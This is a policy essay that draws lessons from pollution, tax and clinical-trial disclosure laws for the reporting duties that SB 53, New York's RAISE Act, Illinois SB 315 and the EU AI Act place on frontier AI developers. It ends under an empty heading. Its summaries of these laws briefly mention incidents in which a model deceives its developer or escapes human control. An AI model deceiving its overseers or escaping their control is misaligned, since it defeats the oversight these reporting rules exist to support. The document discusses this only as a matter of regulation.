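# What tax, pollution and clinical trial disclosure laws teach about reporting rules for frontier AI developers

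## What the disclosure laws require

Under mandatory disclosure, the state requires companies to report facts about themselves and leaves much of the response to whoever reads the reports. US companies have filed standardised financial statements under securities law since the 1930s. Legislators later applied the method to toxic chemicals, medical research and the taxes of multinational companies. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now enacted disclosure laws for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

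California's AI law has applied for less than a year, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US pollution law dates from 1986, the clinical trial law from 2007 and the international tax reports from the mid-2010s, so researchers have had time to study how companies fill in the forms and how readers use them. Applying those lessons to AI first requires knowing what each law makes companies report, and to whom.

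### Disclosure, voluntary reports, audits and licences

A disclosure regime is a law that requires a class of organisations to report specified facts in a specified format, to the public or to an authority. Its drafters must decide which organisations it covers (usually by a size threshold), what they must report, in what format, who receives the reports and what happens to a company that does not file. The format matters more than it may seem, because it determines whether readers can compare reports. If two factories each describe their "approach to emissions" in a few paragraphs, they disclose some information, but not in a form that readers can tabulate and compare.

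Voluntary reporting can look much like mandatory reporting on paper, but the company chooses what to include, may change the layout the next year and faces no penalty if it stops. AI developers reported in this way before any law required them to. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these commitments among the lightest. In SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, California's legislature finds that the major developers already publish safety documents but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently, and it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

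In an audit, someone independent of the company checks its records or conduct against a standard and states whether they meet it. Not all disclosure laws require audits. US pollution reporting has no yearly outside audit of each filing, while the Illinois AI law requires an annual audit in addition to the developer's own reports.

Licensing goes further, because the company needs permission before it acts and the authority may refuse. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but none of the four AI laws requires it. The rules in New York and Illinois resemble licensing in form. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has copied the rule. But the statement lists only the developer's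 names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. The scheme is therefore a register with a fee, and a model does not have to pass any safety test before its developer can file.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The following summer, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Residents near American chemical plants had no general right to know what the plants stored or released. Congress gave them that right in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Section 313 of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of the toxic chemicals that each covered facility releases or manages as waste each year.

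Each facility, meaning a single site, reports separately, rather than the company that owns it. A facility must report if it belongs to a listed industry (originally manufacturing, later also metal mining, electricity generation, hazardous waste treatment and some others), has the equivalent of ten or more full-time employees, and crosses a threshold for at least one chemical on a list of roughly 800 entries. The standard threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the facility manufactures or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way, such as for cleaning. Thresholds are far lower for substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, such as lead (100 pounds), mercury (10 pounds) and dioxins (a tenth of a gram). All of these thresholds measure how much of a chemical the facility handles, not how much it releases, so a facility that handles 9,000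 pounds of an ordinary listed solvent and lets it all evaporate doesn't have to report, while one that handles 30,000 pounds must report even if it releases nothing.

The facility files a separate Form R for each chemical above its threshold, by 1 July for the previous calendar year. It reports releases by where they went: into the air through stacks or through leaks and evaporation, into named rivers or lakes, into underground wells, or onto land. It also reports the quantities it recycled, burned for energy, treated or shipped to other sites. Since the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, it must also report what it did to reduce the waste at its source. Facilities with small amounts of waste may file a shorter certification, Form A, which has no release figures.

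A plant must use any monitoring data it already has, but the law does not require it to install new instruments. If it has no data, it may report a reasonable estimate, such as a calculation from standard emission factors. Plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and to the state. The 1986 act required the EPA to put the data in a public computer database, which was unusual at the time. A company may withhold the name of a chemical as a trade secret, but it must justify the claim to the EPA and still report the quantities under a generic name. The act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum above $70,000.

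### Country-by-country reporting

A multinational group publishes consolidated accounts, which merge sales in Germany and profits in Bermuda into worldwide totals. This makes it hard to see profit shifting, which is booking profit in a low-tax country when the activity that earned it took place elsewhere. In 2003 the British accountant Richard Murphy drafted a standard under which companies would break their accounts down by country. Tax campaigners took up the idea, and governments followed after the financial crisis. Three versions are now in force, and they differ in who gets to read the reports.

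The widest tax disclosure rule keeps companies' reports confidential. In October 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules, finished a fifteen-point plan against tax avoidance. The plan's thirteenth action calls for a country-by-country report from corporate groups with consolidated revenue of at least €750 million in the previous year, or a near equivalent in local currency ($850 million in the United States). The parent company files the report with its home tax authority within twelve months of the end of the financial year. The authority then passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the group operates, if an exchange agreement links them. The first reports covered financial years that began in 2016.

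The main table has one row per country. Its columns are revenue (split between outside customers and other companies in the same group), profit or loss before tax, income tax paid in cash, income tax accrued for the year, stated capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets. A second table lists every company in the group with its country and line of business. An official can use the main table to work out the effective tax rate, which is the tax paid or accrued divided by the profit before tax, and to compare the profit with the staff and assets that might explain it. Under OECD rules, a tax authority may use the report to help decide which companies to examine, but may not raise a tax bill on the basis of the report alone. Each country sets its own penalties. In Britain the fine for a missed report is £300 plus up to £60 for each further day, and the fine for an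 inaccurate one is up to £3,000.

Article 89 of the EU's 2013 directive on bank capital requires banks and investment firms to publish the names and activities of their entities, and their turnover, number of employees, profit or loss before tax, tax on that profit and any public subsidies, for every country where they have an establishment. The rule has no revenue threshold. Banks first published some of this information in 2014 and published all of it from 2015. Their auditors must check it.

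In 2021 the EU extended public reporting to large companies in general. Directive 2021/2101 covers groups with revenue above €750 million in each of the last two financial years, including groups based outside the EU if they have a sizeable subsidiary or branch inside it. It applies to financial years starting on or after 22 June 2024, and companies must publish within twelve months of the year's end. Most first reports are therefore due in 2026, by 31 December for companies whose financial year is the calendar year. Companies report similar items to those the OECD lists, but not tangible assets or stated capital. They must give separate figures for each EU member state and for each jurisdiction on the EU's lists of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, but may combine the rest of the world into a single total. They may also withhold commercially sensitive items for up to five years, except those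 about the listed jurisdictions. National law sets the penalties here too.

### ClinicalTrials.gov

A drug company that runs five trials and publishes only the two that went well can mislead readers even if both articles are accurate. To make unpublished trials visible, researchers and medical editors long argued for trial registries, public databases that record a trial before it starts. The United States opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, under a 1997 law meant mainly to help patients with serious diseases find trials to join. Pressure for more disclosure came in 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. In section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress expanded the duty to register trials and added a duty to report their results.

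The duty to disclose a clinical trial falls on the "responsible party", normally the trial's sponsor, which may be a company, university or hospital. It covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not phase 1 trials (early safety studies of drugs) or small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry must give the intervention, the study design, the planned number of participants and the conditions for taking part. It must also give the primary outcome, which is the main measurement used to judge the treatment, and say when investigators will measure it.

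Results are due within one year of the primary completion date, the day investigators collect the last participant's data for the primary outcome. The sponsor enters them in a fixed set of tables that show how many people started and finished in each group, their characteristics at the start, the result for each primary and secondary outcome with its statistical analysis, and the adverse events. If the FDA has not yet approved the product, or the sponsor is seeking approval for a new use, the sponsor can certify this and postpone the results for up to two more years.

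The detailed regulation, known as the final rule, took effect on 18 January 2017. It defined which trials the law covers, extended results reporting to products that never reach the market, and required sponsors to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, checks submissions for obvious errors and posts them publicly. The 2007 act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and up to $10,000 more per day if the sponsor has not corrected the violation within 30 days of a notice. Inflation adjustments have since raised both figures above $14,000. Federal funders must also withhold remaining grant money from a grantee who has not reported.

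### What frontier AI developers must report

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total, called training compute, includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have most of the duties, and only they face penalties.

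A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The text in AGORA lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds at which a model is considered dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also follow the framework, because a breach counts as a violation of the act.

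Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model no later than the day they release it. Every report must contain seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third parties took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that the model carries out largely unsupervised, or the model's escape from human control. Developers may put all this into the system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its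 tests, risks and safeguards. The report does not have to include training compute, although training compute determines whether the law applies.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. These range from deaths after a theft of model weights to certain cases of a model deceiving its own developer. Developers, and members of the public who know of an incident, submit these reports in confidence through Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. The public gets only an anonymised, aggregated digest,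 which Cal OES must produce every year from 1 January 2027.

California lets developers decide what good risk management involves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, describes an approach in which the government trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, but gains the power to verify their claims. The act specifies the topics developers must cover, whereas the older regimes specify quantities to report, such as the pounds of a chemical that a plant releases into a river. A developer must summarise the results of whatever assessments its own framework calls for.

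New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced most of the act's text with that of California's law. It added the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

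New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and that period can start once they have learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if they aren't certain. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the filings. Unlike its Californian counterpart, it has a general power to write rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

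Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that it is the first US state AI law to require independent audits. The act copies California's text almost clause by clause and takes effect in two steps. Incident reports and disclosure statements are required from 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit are required a year later. The duty to publish transparency reports has no such delay. This is slightly odd, because the reports mainly summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require, although California already will. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

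The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued its reports, but does not judge whether the models are safe. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and keeps a running comparison of these laws, calls this a procedural audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

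The EU's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and it places extra duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. A Code of Practice explains how to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which such a company might do so through a point-by-point comparison with a code and may receive more requests for information.

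The American laws require developers to publish the framework and the model report on their websites, while the Code requires developers to send them to the AI Office. The AI Office must receive the model report before the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, and documents the risk analysis, the safeguards and any work by outside evaluators. The developer publishes a summary of the framework or the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. For unresolved incidents, the Code also requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, while the state laws leave this follow-up optional.

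These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Unlike the state penalties, the fine under Article 101 of the act scales with the company's size.

The table compares the four sets of rules as they stand in early December 2026. The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill.

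| | California: SB 53 (from 1 January 2026) | New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois: SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice (from 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at accredited universities in the state is exempt | As California | Providers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market, with exemptions and designations by the Commission |
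| What is published | Safety framework; transparency report with each model | As California, with a more detailed framework; the state lists developers that have filed disclosure statements | As California, with machine-readable summaries; audit summary and redacted audit report; state list of developers | Summaries of the framework and model report, only where necessary for systemic risk |
| What is filed in confidence | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | As California | As California | Full framework, model report and incident reports, to the AI Office |
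| Incident deadlines | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day without a disclosure statement | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

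In all three states, a developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

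The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws, so far without success. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts as of 29 November. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. None of these is a statute, and by then no court had ruled for the task force or endorsed the commission's theory. A further executive order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary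 scheme in which companies can give the government early access to their models for testing before release, according to a CSIS report.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It would create national rules on model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws contain. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, published a different plan on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that under her plan, state laws that protect the public more than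 the federal act would remain in force, and the federal act would override weaker ones. Democrats take over the House in January, and the bill is being revised toward her plan.

California and New York may each designate a federal incident reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule then satisfies the state's incident reporting duty, though New York would still require a copy of every report. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

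## Deciding who is meant to act on the reports

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier AI. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that greater transparency can help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. That audience includes nearly everyone, which makes it hard to draft a reporting rule for, because different readers, such as insurers and journalists, need different information. A published figure also changes nothing at a company until someone responds to it in a way the company cares about.

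### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen disclosure policies, including pollution reports, food labels and car safety ratings. They found that the policies worked only when people received facts they wanted at a time and place where they could act on them. They call the route from publication to changed conduct the action cycle. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), divides it into six steps:

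1. A law requires companies to disclose something.
2. The companies produce information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.
3. A reader notices the information, understands it and weighs it.
4. The reader acts differently, for example by buying another product or complaining to an official.
5. The company notices and works out why.
6. The company changes what it does.

The cycle can break at any of these points, including the last two, which are easy to forget. A carmaker that loses sales because of a poor rollover rating needs three or four years to redesign the car. A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers wanted less sugar.

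Readers often fail to get past step 3. American employers must keep data sheets on the hazardous chemicals in their workplaces. In one test that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Clearer writing would have had a limited effect, because few workers can easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

Fung and colleagues also distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that is effective. If shoppers read the new labels and switch to cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour but have not achieved the law's purpose of reducing heart disease.

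Companies sometimes respond to disclosure rules before the public sees the required information. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the public saw any Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) figures, and food companies brought out healthier products before labels became compulsory. These early responses are encouraging for disclosure, but a study that looks for change only after publication will miss some of them.

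### Investors

The EPA first published TRI data in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton studied the share prices of 436 listed companies that had reported releases. He used an event study, which compares a share's return on a given day with the return expected from the whole market's movement. On the day of publication, the companies' shares did worse than expected, and the average company lost $4.1 million in market value, a very small loss for a large manufacturer.

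Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the emissions data were published later cut their emissions by more than their industry peers did.

Linda Bui found that this line of research usually overstates its evidence because it treats each company as an independent observation. The companies all share a single event date, so any other news that hit polluting industries that day would have moved their shares together. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, corrected for this in a study of petroleum companies and found no significant fall in share prices. Companies that reported to the TRI did about as well as those that did not. Her test covers one industry, whose pollution was probably no surprise, so it does not refute Hamilton's result for the rest.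 Massier and Römer (2012), in *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, found that listed German companies lost value when the European register of pollutant emissions came out. They estimated the companies' returns jointly, which partly addresses Bui's objection.

*Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) reviewed studies of share prices after oil spills and prosecutions. Several found that the losses roughly matched the fines and clean-up costs investors expected, with no further loss from a damaged reputation. If the same holds for disclosure, investors put pressure on a company mainly when they expect action from regulators or courts, and will react little to a bad report that has no legal consequences.

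### Residents

If people learned from the TRI that a local plant polluted more than they had thought, nearby house prices should have fallen, then recovered as the plant cleaned up.

Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, tested whether reported pollution releases affected house prices in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes. Their price indexes used repeat sales of the same houses, so a change in the kind of house on the market could not distort them. Between 1987 and 1992 the state's reported releases fell by 70%, though actual releases may not have fallen as far. House prices did not respond significantly to the first publication of the data or to the later reductions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.5%, even where releases had fallen by much more than average. The result was the same for the most hazardous chemicals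 and in towns where many people read newspapers.

Plants also did not clean up more in places where residents seemed likely to organise, such as those with more graduates or registered voters. Releases fell most where they had started highest. This weakens Konar and Cohen's finding too, because the companies that investors punished may simply have had the most to cut.

ZIP codes are large, so data at that level could miss an effect limited to the homes closest to a plant. Bui and Mayer describe a study of the Philadelphia area that used exact house locations. It found no effect on house prices beyond a quarter of a mile and, if anything, slightly higher prices next to the plants. Bui and Mayer also point out that a manufacturer may not mind when nearby property loses value, since cheaper land makes it easier to expand. In that case the cycle breaks at step 5 even if every resident has read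 the data.

Some evidence points the other way. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional TRI data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution, although changed beliefs alone put no pressure on a plant. Cohen cites a comparison of states which found that emissions fell further where more people belonged to environmental groups, but those states may also have had stricter regulators.

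The best result for disclosure to residents comes from tap water. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breach of the legal limits. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 Massachusetts systems from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by 30% to 44%. Customers could not switch supplier, so the reduction must have come from complaints and local politics, or from managers' dislike of sending out bad news. Unlike the TRI, the report arrived at the reader's home and stated whether the supplier had broken the law.

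### Consumers

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, an A, B or C, in the window. This disclosure seems unusually well suited to its readers, because diners know letter grades from school and see them when they are choosing where to eat.

*The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. According to the Transparency Policy Project, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A grade and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when grading began to 83% in 2003.

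The health result, a 20% drop in hospital admissions relative to the rest of California, became a standard argument for simple disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, retested it with more than five times as much hospital data, covering 1983 to 2009, and with separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. In the version published in 2019, they conclude that the evidence does not support the finding. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades appeared, so illness there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak faded.

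In their reply to the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their original conclusion. They report that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They concede that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggest that the rule may have influenced neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but if a regional outbreak affected the figures, the neighbouring counties are the natural comparison, so the critics' argument is stronger. The grades clearly changed where people ate, but whether they made anyone healthier is uncertain. The higher scores don't settle it, because the inspectors who gave them knew that the grade would hang in the window.

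### Managers, and readers who already had the data

Managers at a company and its rivals also read its disclosures. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched competitors' TRI figures closely to see how the companies ranked, including their own. This evidence is self-reported, but it would explain why plants cut releases without much pressure from residents.

A study of mine safety tests something close to this. The federal mine safety agency has long posted each American mine's safety violations and injuries online. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required listed mine owners to repeat their safety records in their financial reports. Because this information was already public, any effect of the requirement had to come from where the information appeared.

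Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change over the same period in a group that is not. At mines whose owners had to repeat the data in their financial reports, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies did spend time on safety. The comparison would mislead if inspectors became stricter with listed owners than with others after the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people a few months before the law passed.

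Investors who had never looked at the agency's website may have noticed the figures in a document they already used. The executives who had to sign that document may have noticed them too. Either way, a drafter who wants directors to know about a failed safety test can easily require the company to include it in a report that directors approve.

### Public officials

Some of the clearest successes of disclosure depended on regulators, even though disclosure is often described as an alternative to regulation. Bui found that refineries in states with specific targets for toxic pollution had markedly lower toxic emissions per unit of output than refineries elsewhere. She also found that much of the decline in toxic emissions was a by-product of ordinary limits on other air pollutants. She concludes that if TRI reporting itself led companies to clean up, it most likely did so because state and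 local governments used the data to write stricter rules. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, similarly finds that disclosure across environmental law has mostly failed where it relied on persuasion or markets and shows most promise where the information has a legal use.

Mortgage lending shows how this can work. Since 1975 American banks have had to disclose data on their home loans, now broken down by neighbourhood and by the borrower's race, sex and income. Local campaign groups use the data to build cases against particular banks. Regulators consider the data when a bank asks permission to merge, and banks have tended to improve their lending before they apply. Fung and colleagues count this disclosure policy among the most effective they studied. The data inform a decision that officials have to make on a known date, and officials can refuse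 the merger.

None of the American AI laws creates that kind of decision, since even the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois contain nothing about safety.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that requiring disclosure is a mistake because it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must present them well, and readers must find, understand and use them. Most people dislike complicated decisions and avoid studying for them, and many lack the literacy or numeracy to follow the forms. Simplifying the forms does not help much, because the loan or medical treatment they describe is itself complicated.

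They also blame the way legislatures work. Each new duty to disclose looks cheap and almost nobody objects to it, so lawmakers keep adding more until there are too many disclosures to read. Lawmakers can also claim to have dealt with the problem, which reduces the pressure on them to pass a rule that might work.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies some of this criticism to AI. Its main American example is AB 2013, a separate California law that makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. The paper describes three fallacies, each of which leaves a gap.

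The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. She can't learn this from a summary disclosing only that the data include copyrighted works. She would need a way to search the data for her own text, which AB 2013 does not require developers to provide.

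The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring companies to report and being able to make them report truthfully. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the most likely legal route carries penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. The paper compares this with food labels, which are often used as a model for AI policy. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

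The outcome gap is the failure of accurate reports to improve conduct. Readers may not understand a report, or may have no better product to switch to, because nearly all developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also satisfy the law with vague descriptions, without changing what they do.

SB 53 has stronger enforcement than AB 2013, with far higher penalties. But it also doesn't fully specify what developers must report, because each developer chooses which assessments of catastrophic risk it will have to report.

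In defence of disclosure, Richard Craswell's *Static versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) argues that critics often apply the wrong test. A label can improve products even if it doesn't improve most shoppers' choices, provided manufacturers expect at least a minority to notice it. The food companies that changed their products before labelling began are an example.

Ordinary people also don't have to read the reports themselves. Few small investors study company accounts, but analysts do it for them. Shen and colleagues, who criticize current policy but not disclosure itself, recommend designing AI disclosure rules for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can explain the results to the public. They also want each rule to have one clear aim and a standard format. But intermediaries introduce errors of their own. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by pounds released, regardless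 of toxicity, which encouraged managers to reduce the weight of their emissions rather than the harm they could do.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's strongest evidence concerns borrowers, patients and internet users given forms they never asked for. Frontier AI reports have a different audience, and there are far fewer companies to follow. About 23,000 facilities reported to the TRI in 1999, but only a small number of companies train models above the legal thresholds, so a few specialists could read everything they publish. However, the objection that readers may have no power to act on what they read still applies to these specialists.

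### Who could act on a frontier developer's report

Diners avoid dirty restaurants to protect themselves, but catastrophic harm from AI, like factory pollution, would fall mostly on people other than the customer. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, another company that buys access to the same model bears only a small part of the harm, just as someone who buys paint rarely lives beside the factory that made it. Customers may therefore press developers about reliability and data leaks while ignoring the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers. For those risks, drafters should design reports first for officials with powers over the developer, then for insurers and investors who would bear some of the cost, and for researchers and staff who can tell officials when a report is wrong.

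The table sets out what each reader could do, what it would need, and what the laws described above provide.

| Reader | What it could do | What it would need in the report | What it gets now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Investigate, sue, write stricter rules | Claims specific enough to prove false, with the records behind them | Confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risk in the states; full frameworks and model reports in the EU |
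| Insurers | Raise the price of cover or refuse it | Incidents by cause and size of loss, with a measure of how much customers used the model | An anonymised yearly digest in California from 2027 |
| Business customers | Choose another model or demand contract terms | Results for the exact version on sale and for their own kind of use, before they sign | A transparency report on release day, with little on everyday failures |
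| Investors in listed AI companies | Sell shares, question directors | Incidents, breaches and likely legal costs, inside the financial reports they already read | Safety documents on the developer's website |
| Researchers | Repeat tests, compare developers, publicise weak results | Test methods, settings and full results in a common format | Summaries, machine-readable only under Illinois law |
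| Staff | Notice when practice departs from the published framework and report it | Commitments precise enough for an employee to recognise a breach, and a safe channel | The framework, and protection under SB 53 for employees who work on critical safety risks |

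## Defining measures that can be compared

Researchers need results in a common format to compare AI developers, but that alone doesn't make the figures comparable. Multinationals have filled in the same country-by-country table since 2016, but for years outsiders could not tell whether two companies meant the same thing by "profit". In pollution databases, plants report pounds of chemicals that differ enormously in toxicity, and in clinical trial databases, sponsors describe their main outcome in a text box with few constraints.

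### Counting the same profit twice

Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 and pays 20 in tax. It pays the remaining 80 as a dividend to a holding company, which passes the money on to the parent. Neither recipient owes tax on the dividend, as is common within corporate groups. If every company counts what it receives as profit, the group reports the following:

| Company | Profit before tax | Tax | Effective tax rate |
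|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Holding company | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Parent | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 260 | 20 | 7.7% |

The group actually made 100 in profit and paid 20% of it in tax. Each extra holding company in the chain would add another 80 of profit that doesn't exist. If the holding company is in Luxembourg, the report also shows untaxed profit in a place with hardly any staff, which is the pattern tax officials look for when they suspect profit shifting.

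The original instructions told companies to leave these dividends out of revenue but did not mention profit. According to the OECD's *Important disclaimer regarding the limitations of the Country-by-Country report statistics* (2023), some countries then told companies to exclude the dividends from profit, some said to include them, and others gave no guidance. Companies could explain their choice in a notes field, but the notes have no standard format. Partnership profit may also be counted twice, once in a row for "stateless" entities and again in the partners' country. The OECD therefore cautions against calculating effective tax rates from the published statistics.

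The error varies a lot between companies. *The Long Way to Tax Transparency* (Godar, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2023) examined reports that 35 multinationals had published voluntarily. In those reports, dividends and similar items mattered little on average but could be substantial for a single company. An average correction therefore won't make individual companies' reports comparable.

### How much the double counting matters

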